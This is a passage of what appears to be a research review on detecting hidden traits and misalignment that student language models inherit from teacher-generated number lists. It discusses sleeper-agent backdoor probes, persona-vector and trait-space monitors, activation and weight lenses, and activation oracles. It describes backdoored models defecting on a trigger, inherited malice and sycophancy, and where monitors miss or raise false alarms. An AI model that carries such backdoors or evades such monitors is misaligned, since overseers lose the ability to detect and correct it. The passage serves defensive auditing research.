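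The control experiments make this result look like weaker evidence that the probe read the model's intentions. The probe found nothing in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, so it wasn't simply detecting the year. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, where one answer was plainly false, reached AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The model's activations on the two kinds of coding prompt were so far apart that many directions could separate them. At a little under half the model's depth, whether the model would defect was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic's researchers warned that the backdoor training may have produced this separation, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it.

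*Curved Inference II* (2026) develops the same objection. It argues that training a model to respond to a binary trigger encourages it to separate its inputs along a line, whereas deception that develops gradually from context is unlikely to be so neatly separable. The sleeper-agent results cannot settle this prediction because it concerns models unlike the ones tested.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the probe carries over from one backdoor to another. They rebuilt it from fifty yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open-weight models with a variety of backdoors. Two versions of the probe scored AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74. Anthropic fitted and tested each probe on the same model, while Mahmoud and colleagues moved a fixed direction from one backdoored model to others,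 so this is not a failed replication. But an auditor who has to choose a direction before seeing the trait is closer to Mahmoud and colleagues' situation than to Anthropic's.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the direction to steer the models. For three of the backdoors, adding it on clean prompts produced the backdoored behaviour at least 99 per cent of the time, but subtracting it on triggered prompts cut the backdoors' success by only 38, 4 and 1 per cent. So a direction can be enough to cause a behaviour even when the model mostly relies on something else to produce it. A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the direction can cause the behaviour or whether the model relies on it, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, decoding information from a model does not show that the model uses it.

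The sleeper-agent results show that a probe built from a crude contrast can detect a strongly represented state. We can't infer much from them about how far training on numbers would shift a student's activations, because subliminal students have no trigger and were not trained on paired examples with and without the trait.

### Persona vectors as monitors of fine-tuning

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the difference of means to character traits, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Researchers prompt a model to show a trait such as "evil" in some replies and suppress it in others, then subtract the average activations for the second set from those for the first. Projecting a model's activations onto this vector at intervals during fine-tuning shows whether training is moving the model towards the trait. Researchers have also used persona vectors to compare a model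 before and after training, and the vectors can help screen training data before a student is trained.

The evil vector is an obvious candidate for detecting inherited misalignment. Models that become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code appear to move along this kind of direction. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes experiments in which adding such a vector induced misalignment and subtracting it suppressed misalignment.

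Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested an evil vector as an alarm for misalignment. They fine-tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on data that included risky financial advice and subtle misinformation, and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A regression fitted on earlier training runs with known outcomes predicted this percentage from movement along the vector. The alarm missed 8 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (3.7 per cent) but went off for 64 of 251 safe ones (25.5 per cent).

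They did much better with seven directions at once, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They built each direction from the base model's activations under five prompts that embody the trait and five that contradict it, each combined with thirty questions. They then ran every checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts and projected its average activation difference onto each direction. A regression on all seven values missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 per cent of safe ones. With seven random directions instead, it missed 43.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of directions matters a great deal.

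Single directions gave false alarms because fine-tuning moved all four models mainly along one shared axis, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary school mathematics moved the model in nearly the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but less far. Nghiem and colleagues also trained matched pairs of models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless answers moved the model 72 per cent as far as the dangerous ones but caused almost no misaligned behaviour. The pattern across the seven traits still separated the two, with 6.2 per cent misses and 0.9 per cent false alarms.

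Calibration is the larger problem for an auditor of subliminal students, because the regression was fitted to models trained on overtly harmful data. The activations of a student trained on filtered numbers might shift much less, or in a different pattern, for the same amount of misbehaviour. When the researchers removed most of the clearly misaligned examples from the calibration runs, the miss rate rose to 68 per cent. When they applied one version of the monitor to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating, it missed every dangerous checkpoint.

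One test dataset consisted of number lists, but it doesn't fill this gap. The lists contained numbers with negative associations, the kind that Cloud and colleagues filtered out, and training on them shifted the four models very little and made none of them dangerous. The monitor correctly raised no alarm, but this doesn't show whether it would detect misalignment in a student that had inherited it.

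### A probe on students trained only on numbers

Amjith and colleagues ran the closest direct test. They built probes for known traits on the base model and applied them to students trained only on number lists, using images unrelated to the trait as inputs. This is a demanding test because the students' training data contained no images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a separate encoder turns an image into tokens, which the language model processes alongside the text. Training changed only the language model.

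The direction for an animal came from 60 photographs of it and 60 photographs of ten other animals. For colours the researchers used plain colour patches, and for patterns and art styles they used generated pictures of everyday objects. The unrelated inputs were 160 images of landscapes and other scenes, clouds, and other animals. The researchers then computed

Δ_t = (h̄_student − h̄_base) · d_t / ‖d_t‖²,

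where h̄ is the average activation over the unrelated images, d_t is the direction for trait t and ‖d_t‖ is its length. They averaged the result over layers 24 to 32 of the model's 36. The result is the fraction of the distance from other concepts to the trait that the images have moved, which was 44 per cent in the toy example earlier.

Fifty-three of the 56 students moved towards their teacher's trait. Thirty of the students had animal or colour traits, with five training runs for each of six traits. The other 26 had one run per trait. The table gives the average shifts from Amjith and colleagues, as percentages of the full distance. Its last column shows how far the teacher's system prompt moves the base model on the same images.

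| Kind of trait | Students of that trait | Control students | Base model with the teacher's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (3) | 5.0 | −0.08, averaged with colours | 22.7 |
| Colours (3) | 5.9 | −0.08, averaged with animals | 12.9 |
| Patterns (4) | 23.8 | 0.26 | 62.6 |
| Art styles (4) | 9.0 | −0.07 | 38.7 |
| Objects and other animals (18) | 2.4 | 0.00 | 18.9 |

The control students barely moved on average, so training on numbers does not produce the shift by itself. The shift is also specific to the trait. Each of the 30 animal and colour students lay further towards its own trait than did students of the other two traits in its category, and further than a control student from a run with the same random seed. In a second model family, Molmo2, all 18 students moved towards their traits, by 2.9 per cent on average.

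The size of the shift matters more for detection than the count of 53, because any movement towards the trait counts as a success. The average of 5.44 per cent given earlier for animal and colour students came from training on 100,000 number lists. After 10,000 lists, the number Cloud and colleagues used for their owl student, the average was 0.81 per cent, though this figure is less certain because it comes from one training run per trait. Even with 100,000 lists, three of the 56 students failed to move towards their trait. When the researchers left out the photographs of other animals and kept only scenes and clouds, the average hardly changed, but five of the 30 animal and colour students no longer moved towards their trait. An auditor with a single student and a reading of 0.8 per cent would need many control students to know whether the shift was meaningful.

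The probe can also mislead when its examples represent the trait badly. When the base model was prompted to love teal, its activations on unrelated images moved 7.3 per cent away from teal. A probe built from teal patches would therefore miss the preference in that model.

The shift affects how students respond to images. Amjith and colleagues showed them photographs that gradually changed into pictures of another animal or became clearer. In such tests, 26 of the 30 animal and colour students recognised their own trait earlier than students of other traits did. Subtracting the animal students' average shift at the image tokens removed 40 per cent of their bias in naming animals, compared with 10 per cent for a random vector of equal length.

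But students with similar probe scores can behave very differently. Colour students moved as far as animal students on the probe, yet when the researchers used them to guide an image generator, the favourite colours hardly appeared more often. The generator takes an object's colour from the token for that object, such as "dress", and a small shift spread over every token doesn't change that colour. The probe measured a real change in the colour students, but the change didn't affect this task.

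### A topic without an attitude

The most serious limit of the image probe is that an auditor could use it to correctly report that a student's trait involved owls, but not to tell whether the student had inherited a love of owls or a hatred of them. For both owls and crimson, Amjith and colleagues prompted one teacher to love it, another only to think about it all the time, and a third to hate it. Students of all three teachers shifted by similar amounts on the probe.

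The students' text answers preserved more of the difference. When asked for a favourite animal, students of the owl-loving teacher said "owl" in 9 per cent of answers, while students of the owl-hating teacher never did. The gap was much wider for crimson and almost absent for cats.

Even for owls and crimson, the students' answers partly reflected the topic itself, regardless of whether the teacher loved or hated it. On questions about favourites, students of the hating teachers gave the trait a higher log-probability than the base model did, by 1.6 to 3.7 nats (natural-log units). This made the answer roughly 5 to 40 times as likely, though usually still too unlikely to appear. On questions about what the model hates, every student gave the trait a higher probability than the base model, including students of the loving teachers. The students seem to inherit a strong association with the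 topic and, for some traits, a weaker attitude towards it.

The image probe could hardly have detected the attitude, because it was built from photographs of owls and other animals, and nothing in them corresponds to loving or hating owls. Suppose a teacher that loves owls shifts its student's activations by t + a, where t is the topic and a is the attitude, and a teacher that hates owls shifts its student's by t − a. If t and a are at right angles, a probe along t gives both students the same score. A probe for attitude has to keep the topic fixed, for example by subtracting activations under the prompt "You hate owls" from activations under "You love owls". The subtraction cancels t and leaves 2a, and the two students would score in opposite directions along it.

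The directions built from a teacher's prompt in the previous section have the same problem. Comparing a prompt to love cats with a neutral prompt captures both the topic t and the attitude a, so a student that inherited only the topic could match the resulting direction fairly well. Comparing the cat prompt with prompts to love other animals doesn't help, because that removes the shared attitude and keeps the topic.

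The students do retain some information about attitude. When Amjith and colleagues examined the weight changes instead of the activations, using a method they call the weight lens, the top-ranked words for students of hating teachers were negative ones such as "disgusting". So the image probe's failure to detect attitude comes at least partly from how it was built. The distinction between topic and attitude could be essential for a safety audit, because a probe for the topic of deception might give high scores both to students of a teacher that practises deception and to students of one preoccupied with avoiding it.

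### Misalignment inherited from filtered data

The most important case is a student that has inherited misalignment from data that passed a filter. No published experiment appears to have applied an activation probe for misalignment to such a student. The closest is by Liu and colleagues, whose probe uses answer probabilities instead of activations.

Their teacher had a system prompt that made it malicious, and it wrote number lists. The base Qwen2.5-7B gave no misaligned answers in their test, and the student gave 29.5 per cent. To track the change inside the model, the researchers used a fixed set of answers and computed

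drift = w · (ℓ_student − ℓ_base),

where ℓ lists the log-probabilities that a model assigns to those answers, and w is a direction that separates the base model with the biased prompt from the base model with neutral ones. This is the same calculation as an activation probe, with log-probabilities in place of activations. The Qwen student's drift was 1.60, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between runs. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty during training that kept the drift near zero, misaligned answers fell to 6.4 per cent. The direction therefore has a good deal to do with the behaviour, at least in Qwen.

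In Llama 3.1 8B the same test produced a drift of 0.83, again clearly above zero, while misaligned answers stayed at 0.6 per cent. Llama students trained on numbers from a malicious Gemma teacher drifted further, by 1.32, and behaved no worse. An auditor relying on this probe would have raised an alarm about a student with almost no visible misbehaviour. That alarm would be an early warning if other questions would have brought out the malice, and a false positive if not. Liu and colleagues also built the probe from the teacher's own prompt, which an auditor would not normally have.

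Results on animal preferences are weak evidence of whether a probe can detect misalignment. An animal has a name and a recognisable appearance, so it is easy to collect examples that isolate it. Misalignment is closer to an attitude, the part that the image probe missed, and it can show up in answers about any topic. Unlike a favourite animal, it may also depend on the situation.

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students on a teacher's output probabilities after removing the words that expressed the trait from the training signal. When the trait was a preference for a single word, comparing the student's word probabilities with those of control students detected the preference with an AUC above 0.99. The word itself was almost always among the top candidates.

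Madl then used a teacher that agreed with users' factual claims, true or false. The student acquired 63 per cent of this sycophancy, measured by how much more its agreement rose for false claims than for true ones. The same scan detected that the student was unusual, but none of the words it flagged identified the behaviour, and neutralising them left the sycophancy intact. The scan reads output words, not activations, and the training prompts contained factual claims, so the experiment differs somewhat from training on number lists. It still shows that a method can identify simple preferences almost perfectly but fail to identify a conditional behaviour in the same kind of student.

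Misalignment could in one respect be easier to find than a favourite animal. An auditor has to guess which animal to look for, but the overtly misaligned models of Nghiem and colleagues all moved largely along one axis, which gives the auditor a direction to start from. However, the effect may be too small to detect. On the extreme-sports data, every dangerous checkpoint that their monitor missed had a misalignment rate between 6 and 8.4 per cent. The student that Cloud and colleagues trained on a misaligned teacher's mathematics solutions gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time, so it would be among the cases the monitor is most likely to miss, even if the calibration carried over.

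Researchers already know how to make the students that a proper test would need. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) describes students trained on between 100 and 8,000 filtered number lists from a misaligned teacher, with control students trained on similar amounts of clean data. Running a misalignment probe on these students would show how much inherited misalignment it takes to raise the score above the controls. The test prompts would need to be chosen carefully, because *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that inherited misalignment appears most strongly when a prompt calls for the same task on which the teacher was misaligned, such as giving advice or summarising. A probe run only on unrelated text would work only if the misalignment also left a constant shift in activations, as the animal preferences did.

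## Can activation differences name a trait nobody has guessed?

An auditor who suspects no particular trait has to turn the student's average activation difference, a list of several thousand numbers, into words. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) built the Activation Difference Lens to do this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. In their test on one subliminal student, an AI agent working only from the lens's output correctly identified the student's preference for cats.

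### How the lens works

Minder and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model and the original model on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations over all the samples, which gave five vectors. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text and keeps what the fine-tuning adds across samples. Differences at later tokens contained the same kind of information, but generally less of it.

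They translated each vector into words in two ways. The simpler one, the logit lens, borrows the model's own last step. Normally a model compares its final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a better match makes the token more probable. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies this step directly to the average difference δ:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(δ))

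Here W_U is the table of token vectors, norm rescales δ to the size used in the last step, and softmax turns the match scores into probabilities. However, a vector from the middle of the model may not yet be in a form that the last step can use.

Patchscope avoids this problem by passing the vector through the model's remaining layers. Minder and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model a prompt of repeated token pairs, such as "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. At the question mark, they replaced the model's activation with λδ, the difference multiplied by a strength λ. The model continues the pattern as if the vector were one more token to copy, so its most probable next tokens hint at what the vector represents. They used three versions of the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked high in all three. They also tried 30 strengths, and a language model that hadn't been given the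 trait picked the one whose tokens made the most sense together.

Finally, they added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered twenty ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They set the strength about as high as they could without making the answers incoherent, so that even a faint tendency would dominate the answers.

### The test on 33 models

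To keep the interpretation blind, Minder and colleagues gave the output to an agent built on GPT-5 whose instructions contained no hint about what the model had learned. The agent received the top twenty tokens from each method at each position, plus a steered and an unsteered answer to each request. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Rival agents could question the models too, but they saw only unsteered answers.

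Another language model, given the correct answer, graded each description from 1 to 5. A 1 meant nothing in the description was correct, and a 2 usually required only the rough topic. For a model trained on false baking tips, "baking" earned a 2, while a 5 required more than three quarters of the false claims, at least a quarter of them in exact detail. For the subliminal student, any mention of animals earned a 2, and a general liking for animals earned a 3. A liking for similar animals, such as dogs or tigers, earned a 4, and only an explicit statement that the model had learned to love cats earned a 5.

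The table shows the percentage of models for which each agent reached a given grade. GPT-5 Chat is weaker than GPT-5, and its figures come from one run instead of five.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the lens | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| GPT-5 with the lens | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| GPT-5 without the lens | 50 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Chat with the lens | 0 | 94 | 39 |
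| GPT-5 Chat with the lens | 5 | 97 | 60 |
| GPT-5 Chat without the lens | 50 | 12 | 6 |

The weaker agent rarely found even the broad topic without the lens, but with it did at least as well as the stronger agent, so the lens's output must be fairly easy to interpret. The lens also works without exactly the right base model. For five false facts in two models, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before its chat training, and the agent's grades hardly changed.

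We can learn little about inherited traits from these scores, because only one of the 33 models was a subliminal student. The other 32 had learned from text that was openly about its subject, so anyone with the training data could have found the topic by reading it. Twenty of them had trained on documents that presented false claims as fact, six on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, and six on a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word.

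### The student that loved cats

That model was a Qwen2.5-7B student that Cloud and colleagues had trained on number lists from a cat-loving teacher. In the example Minder and colleagues show, the top Patchscope token was an arrow, at 95 per cent probability, but the prompt's pattern makes an arrow likely there anyway. "Cat" ranked fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth, each with a probability of about 1 per cent or less.

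Steering gave much plainer evidence. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered student began, "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". The agent identified the trait from the lens's output alone, without prompting either model. In one description, which earned a 5, the agent noted that steering produced repetitive text full of "cat, purr, love".

This result comes from one model with one trait. Minder and colleagues chose that model because it was the only open one that reliably showed the preference it was trained to have, and a strong preference is presumably easier to decode than a faint one. The result shows that the lens can name an inherited trait, but we can't infer from it how often the lens would succeed on other subliminal students.

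It is also unclear whether the lens found a love of cats or only the topic of cats. The word "love" in the steered text suggests affection, but there was no student of a cat-hating teacher to compare. Amjith and colleagues found with owls and crimson that students of loving and hating teachers can shift towards the topic by similar amounts. If an agent read steered text full of cats from a cat-hating teacher's student, it might well report a love of cats, especially since models more often have favourite animals than hated ones.

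Patchscope and steering both run on the student, which already favours cats, so some of the cat content could come from the student's weights instead of the vector. The vector probably contributes much of it, though, because Blank and colleagues made the base Qwen model favour cats by adding a cat student's average difference to its activations.

### What theme could lists of numbers share?

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its training error by representing baking regardless of the input, but it then performs worse on other text.

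They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's, as Blank and colleagues did. This increased the error on the training data in all three models. In Qwen and Llama it also reduced the error on ordinary web text, as the explanation predicts. The result for Gemma was unclear because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some damage. The traces were much weaker after more varied training. Ordinary chat training left little or nothing that the lens could detect, and mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace.

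All of the models in the replacement test had learned false facts, and how the explanation applies to the cat student is less clear. The visible theme of that student's training data is numbers, so if it had simply learned to represent what its examples had in common, we would expect the lens to produce digits and commas. Instead, the lens produced cat-related output.

The common theme is most plausibly the teacher's prompt. The cat teacher wrote every list under the same instruction, which made certain numbers slightly more probable. A student that moves its activations in the direction of that instruction will predict all the lists slightly better. If the move makes each number 0.1 per cent more probable, the log-probability of a ten-number list rises by only 0.01 nats, which nobody would notice by reading the list. Over 10,000 lists it rises by 100 nats, and training can pick up such a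 consistent improvement.

On this view, the numbers don't carry the theme through their meaning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* supports this for steered teachers. When the base model read the teachers' lists, its average activations showed no trace of the animal. The researchers also computed gradients, which show how a small change in the activations would affect the model's error on the lists. These gradients correlated with the animal's vector, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama, so shifting the activations toward the animal would help the base model predict the lists.

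For prompted teachers, the same study found no signal in either the activations or the gradients. But the data still contains a theme. Hu and colleagues could usually recover a prompt naming the right animal, even from data that failed to pass on the preference. Both of their Llama 3 students changed very little, although the animal could be recovered from the lists they had trained on. So a constant theme in the data is not enough to create a trait in the student. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning often fails to recover the teacher's prompt or express it in behaviour.

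If the theme is the teacher's prompt, varied training data might not hide it. If a company trained a student on a teacher's code, essays and mathematics, the data would have no visible topic in common, but the teacher's disposition would have influenced all of it. Blank and colleagues found that the cat direction also passes through code and paraphrased text. Adding text from other sources would dilute the theme, but adding more varied text from the same teacher would not necessarily do so. Minder and colleagues did not test their lens on a student trained on such varied text from one teacher.

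### Other subliminal students

The evidence from other students is less encouraging. Hadley and Gultepe could read the animal from a student's average activation differences when its teacher had been steered, but they got mostly nonsense when the teacher had been prompted. The cat student probably had a prompted teacher, like the students in Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, so the two results seem to conflict. But Hadley and Gultepe used other models and measured the differences on number lists instead of web text. They also matched the differences against the output layer's token vectors. This method is close to the logit lens, and the logit lens gave weaker results than Patchscope in Minder and colleagues' tests.

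Amjith and colleagues ran a much larger test on their 30 animal and colour students, all of which had prompted teachers. They built a direction for each candidate word from the base model's activations on short phrases such as "This is a cat". For each student, they ranked the words by how far the student's average activation difference pointed along each word's direction. One version used 30 animals or 30 colours as candidates, and the other used 12,688 English words.

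For comparison, they also ranked the 30 options by the probability each student gave them as answers to a question about its favourite. A third method, the weight lens, measures how strongly the student's LoRA weight changes can write along each word's direction, without using activations. The table shows how many of the 30 students each method got right.

| What Amjith and colleagues used to rank the words | Trait first among 30 options | Trait in the top ten of 12,688 words |
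|---|---|---|
| Average activation difference | 23 | 0 |
| Average activation difference, relative to other students | 27 | 26 |
| Answer probabilities, relative to the base model | 5 | not tested |
| Answer probabilities, relative to other students | 17 | not tested |
| Weight changes (weight lens) | 25 | 30 |

An auditor who already suspects a favourite animal or colour could do well with the activation difference alone, which identified the trait far more often than the students' answers did. The answers tended to be something closely related, such as "hawk" for students of an eagle-loving teacher or "scarlet" for students of a crimson-loving one.

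An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have failed to identify the trait in any of the students. In the full list of words, the trait's median rank was 433, and generic words such as "awesome" came first. This may be because all the teachers had been told to love something, and the large effect their prompts share could easily mask the effect of the specific thing they were told to love, such as owls or crimson.

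Comparing each student with the others removes this shared part, and the trait then reached the top ten for 26 of the 30 students. But to make this comparison, an auditor would have to train other students from the same base model with different traits. The auditor may also not know which shared part to remove.

Amjith and colleagues used neither Patchscope nor steering, so this isn't a direct test of the Activation Difference Lens. Steering in particular might have turned a word ranked 433rd into an obvious theme. Still, the lens starts from the same kind of average, and an agent shown only the top twenty words for these students would not have found the trait among them.

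The weight lens shows that information about the trait was present in the student despite the failure. Without any other students for comparison, it ranked the trait in the top ten of the 12,688 words for all 30 students and first for 24 of them. The misses were close, such as "kitten" for cat and "turquoise" for teal. For a simple trait acquired through LoRA, the weights may therefore be more useful than the activations. The method still needs a list of candidate words, and a disposition such as flattering the user only when they are wrong has no single word to rank.

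### Asking a model about the activations

Instead of a ranked list of words, an auditor might prefer a tool that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with LoRA fine-tuning. The researchers put placeholder tokens in its prompt and, after its second layer, add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

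h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some, it had to describe a system prompt from the activations of a model that had received that prompt. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words before or after the tokens whose activations it received. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one high-end GPU.

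Oracles are a promising tool for studying subliminal students because they are trained to answer questions about system prompts, including what effect a prompt has. Blank and colleagues found that the student's shift resembles the effect of the teacher's prompt. The oracle's training also includes prompts that give a model a personality, which is closer to a disposition than a list of nouns is.

Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with the Activation Difference Lens on six models trained on harmful advice mixed with ordinary chat. They gave the oracle the average activation differences and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent then used the answers to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent's average grade was about 2 out of 5, the same as when it used the lens, which corresponds to identifying the subject of the advice. The oracle needed no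 tuning for each model and had not been trained on activation differences.

In a harder test, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model hinted at but had learned never to say. It was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The researchers also fine-tuned models on biographies of fictional people and asked the oracle about facts such as a person's favourite food, using activations from a prompt that gave only the person's name. The oracles for open-weight models were right about 14 per cent of the time, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35 per cent of the time.

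Karvonen and colleagues did not use a subliminal student in any of their auditing tasks. Their fine-tuned models had either learned from data that stated or hinted at the answer, or received the answer in coded form in the prompt. Testing an oracle on a subliminal student would show whether the oracle can describe a shift that came from data with no readable content.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, without detecting anything else about the model's state. This makes oracles hard to evaluate. Testing on web text unrelated to cats would help, because reconstructing the text would give no clue to the student model's preference for cats. An oracle that still consistently named cats would have to be using the change in the activations.

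Dividing by ‖v‖ in the formula above discards the size of the activation difference. A student that has hardly changed therefore produces an input as strong as one that has changed a great deal, and the oracle will output a description in both cases. Patchscope and steering also rescale the vector, so the auditor has to check its original length separately.

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers don't indicate how certain the oracle is, and cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An auditor learns very little from an answer such as "the student expresses positive feelings about a topic".

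An oracle's failure to mention a trait is also weak evidence that the trait is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept that is present in an activation and one that the oracle can put into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. An auditor who directly asked such an oracle whether a student loves owls could get the wrong answer, even if a linear probe on the same activations would have detected the owl concept.

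## Can the methods tell a student with a trait from one without?

A method that ranks candidate words always puts some word first, even for a student with no trait. Most experiments on reading traits from a student's internals used students known to have a trait and checked whether the right word ranked near the top. An auditor who doesn't know whether a student has a trait must first decide whether the top word reflects one, which requires knowing how the method behaves on students without a trait.

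The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common hidden traits are. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 students, and 10 of them carry a trait. A detector that catches 90 per cent of carriers flags 9 of the 10. If it also flags 5 per cent of the other 990, it raises about 50 false alarms. Only 9 of the roughly 59 flagged students, or about 15 per cent, then have a trait. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent, which is roughly 9 false alarms.

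A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Running an independent detector with the same error rates on only the flagged students would leave about 8 carriers and 2 or 3 students without the trait. But two methods that read the same activation difference are likely to misclassify the same students. If ordinary training shifted a student towards cats, a cat probe and a word ranking would both flag that student. Asking the student direct questions is a more independent second test, provided the trait shows up in its answers.

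### What the weight lens measures

The weight lens is the best-tested candidate for a detector. It ranked the trait in the top ten of 12,688 words for all 30 students in the comparison by Amjith and colleagues.

The lens uses only the changes that LoRA makes to the student's weights. In each layer, two matrices write to the residual stream. One belongs to attention, which moves information between tokens, and the other to the MLP, which processes each token separately. Let ΔW_m be the change to matrix m, and let τ_w be the direction for word w in the base model, scaled to length one. The word's score is

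s(w) = sum over m of ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW_m‖²

where the sum covers both matrices in nine of the later layers.

Suppose training adds the simplest possible change, ΔW = b aᵀ, where a and b are vectors. On an input x, the matrix now adds an extra (a · x) b to the residual stream. The word's score is (τ_w · b)² ‖a‖², which is large when b points along the word's direction, regardless of which inputs trigger the change. The lens therefore needs no test prompts, but a high score doesn't mean that the change has much effect on the texts a student is given. Because the dot product is squared, a change that moves the residual stream away from the direction for cats scores as high as an equal change towards it.

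The lens has no built-in bias towards the traits in the experiment. When random weight changes of the same rank replaced the students' changes, the lens ranked the trait first among 30 options for an average of 1.2 of the 30 students, compared with 1 expected from guessing. With the changes from a control student, it never ranked the trait first.

The students' answers were a much worse guide to the trait, and comparing them with a control student's answers did not help. When Amjith and colleagues ranked the 30 options by how much more probable each was for a student than for a control student, the trait came first for only 1 of the 30 students.

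The lens also worked on less compressed changes. The trait was among the top ten words for all 12 students trained with LoRA at rank 64, and for 10 of 12 at rank 256. All of these students used LoRA, whose compact changes may be easier to read than those from full fine-tuning.

### Ten control students

To use the ranking to detect whether a student has a trait, Amjith and colleagues trained ten control students on numbers from a teacher with no system prompt and recorded every word's score in each one. For any other student, they calculated how many standard deviations each word's score was above that word's average in the controls. The largest of these values is the student's detection score. They scored each control the same way, comparing it with the other nine.

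The methods almost perfectly separated 54 students that had one of six traits from the ten controls. Searching over English words gave every student with a trait a higher score than every control, an AUC of 1.000. Searching over the 30 answer options gave an AUC of 0.998, which corresponds to one wrongly ordered pair of student and control out of 540.

Comparing the largest scores of both groups is essential, because the largest of thousands of scores is high by chance. If 12,688 scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the largest would typically be about 3.8 standard deviations above the average. Estimating the average and the spread from only nine students makes extreme values more common and raises that figure to about 7. The scores of related words rise and fall together, so the real figure should be lower than 7. Even so, a student with no trait could have a word that scores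 5 standard deviations above the controls.

None of the ten controls exceeded the threshold that catches 90 per cent of the students with a trait, but ten is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarm in ten controls is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5 per cent only when p reaches about 0.26:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 95 per cent confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 26 per cent. In the example with 1,000 students, that rate would produce about 257 false alarms alongside 9 real ones. The true rate may well be far lower, but the auditor would need 59 controls without an alarm to rule out a rate above 5 per cent, and about 330 to rule out one above 0.9 per cent. Training that many students for a single audit would be expensive, though the same controls could be reused for every student with the same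 base model and kind of data.

The controls were also easier than those an auditor would face. The controls' teacher had no instructions, whereas every teacher with a trait was prompted to love something. In an experiment on teachers with two favourite colours, Zhao and Zhong used a stricter control, a teacher told that it loved two colours but not which ones. Companies often generate training data from a model with a harmless instruction, such as to be brief and friendly. A student might inherit a trace of that instruction too, and detecting it would be correct but wouldn't help an auditor looking for misalignment.

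### Reading attitude from the weights

The image probe in the same study could not distinguish students of a teacher that loved owls from students of one that hated them. Amjith and colleagues tested the weight lens on the same distinction, using 19 students of teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson and 19 of teachers that loved them.

The original lens ranked the trait among the top three words for all 19 students of loving teachers. For students of hating teachers, it never ranked the trait in the top ten, and the median rank was 1,033. Negative words such as "coward" and "stressful" came first. A version of the lens that included all 36 layers and gave each matrix equal weight ranked "disgusting" first for all 19 students of hating teachers, but for none of the ten controls or the 30 students of loving teachers from the main experiment.

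They then found two ways to recover the object of the disgust. In the first test, they ranked 90 phrases, made from 30 names with "love", with "hate" and alone. The correct phrase, such as "hate owl", came first for 11 of the 19 students of hating teachers and 12 of the 19 students of loving teachers. In the second test, they took the top word, removed its direction from all the others and ranked the rest again, repeating this until they had 20 top words. The trait was among these words for 10 of the 19 students of hating teachers, and none of the three traits appeared for the controls.

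The lens therefore detects attitude, at least one as strong as hatred. But a student's answers may not show the attitude found in its weights. The cat-hating teacher's three students named cats as a loved animal about as often as the cat-loving teacher's students did, and only one of the three often named cats as a hated animal. An auditor who read "disgusting" from their weights and reported that they hated cats would be right about the teacher but wrong about how most of the students ordinarily behave, though some other kind of prompt might bring out the disgust.

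### Training a model to describe its own weight changes

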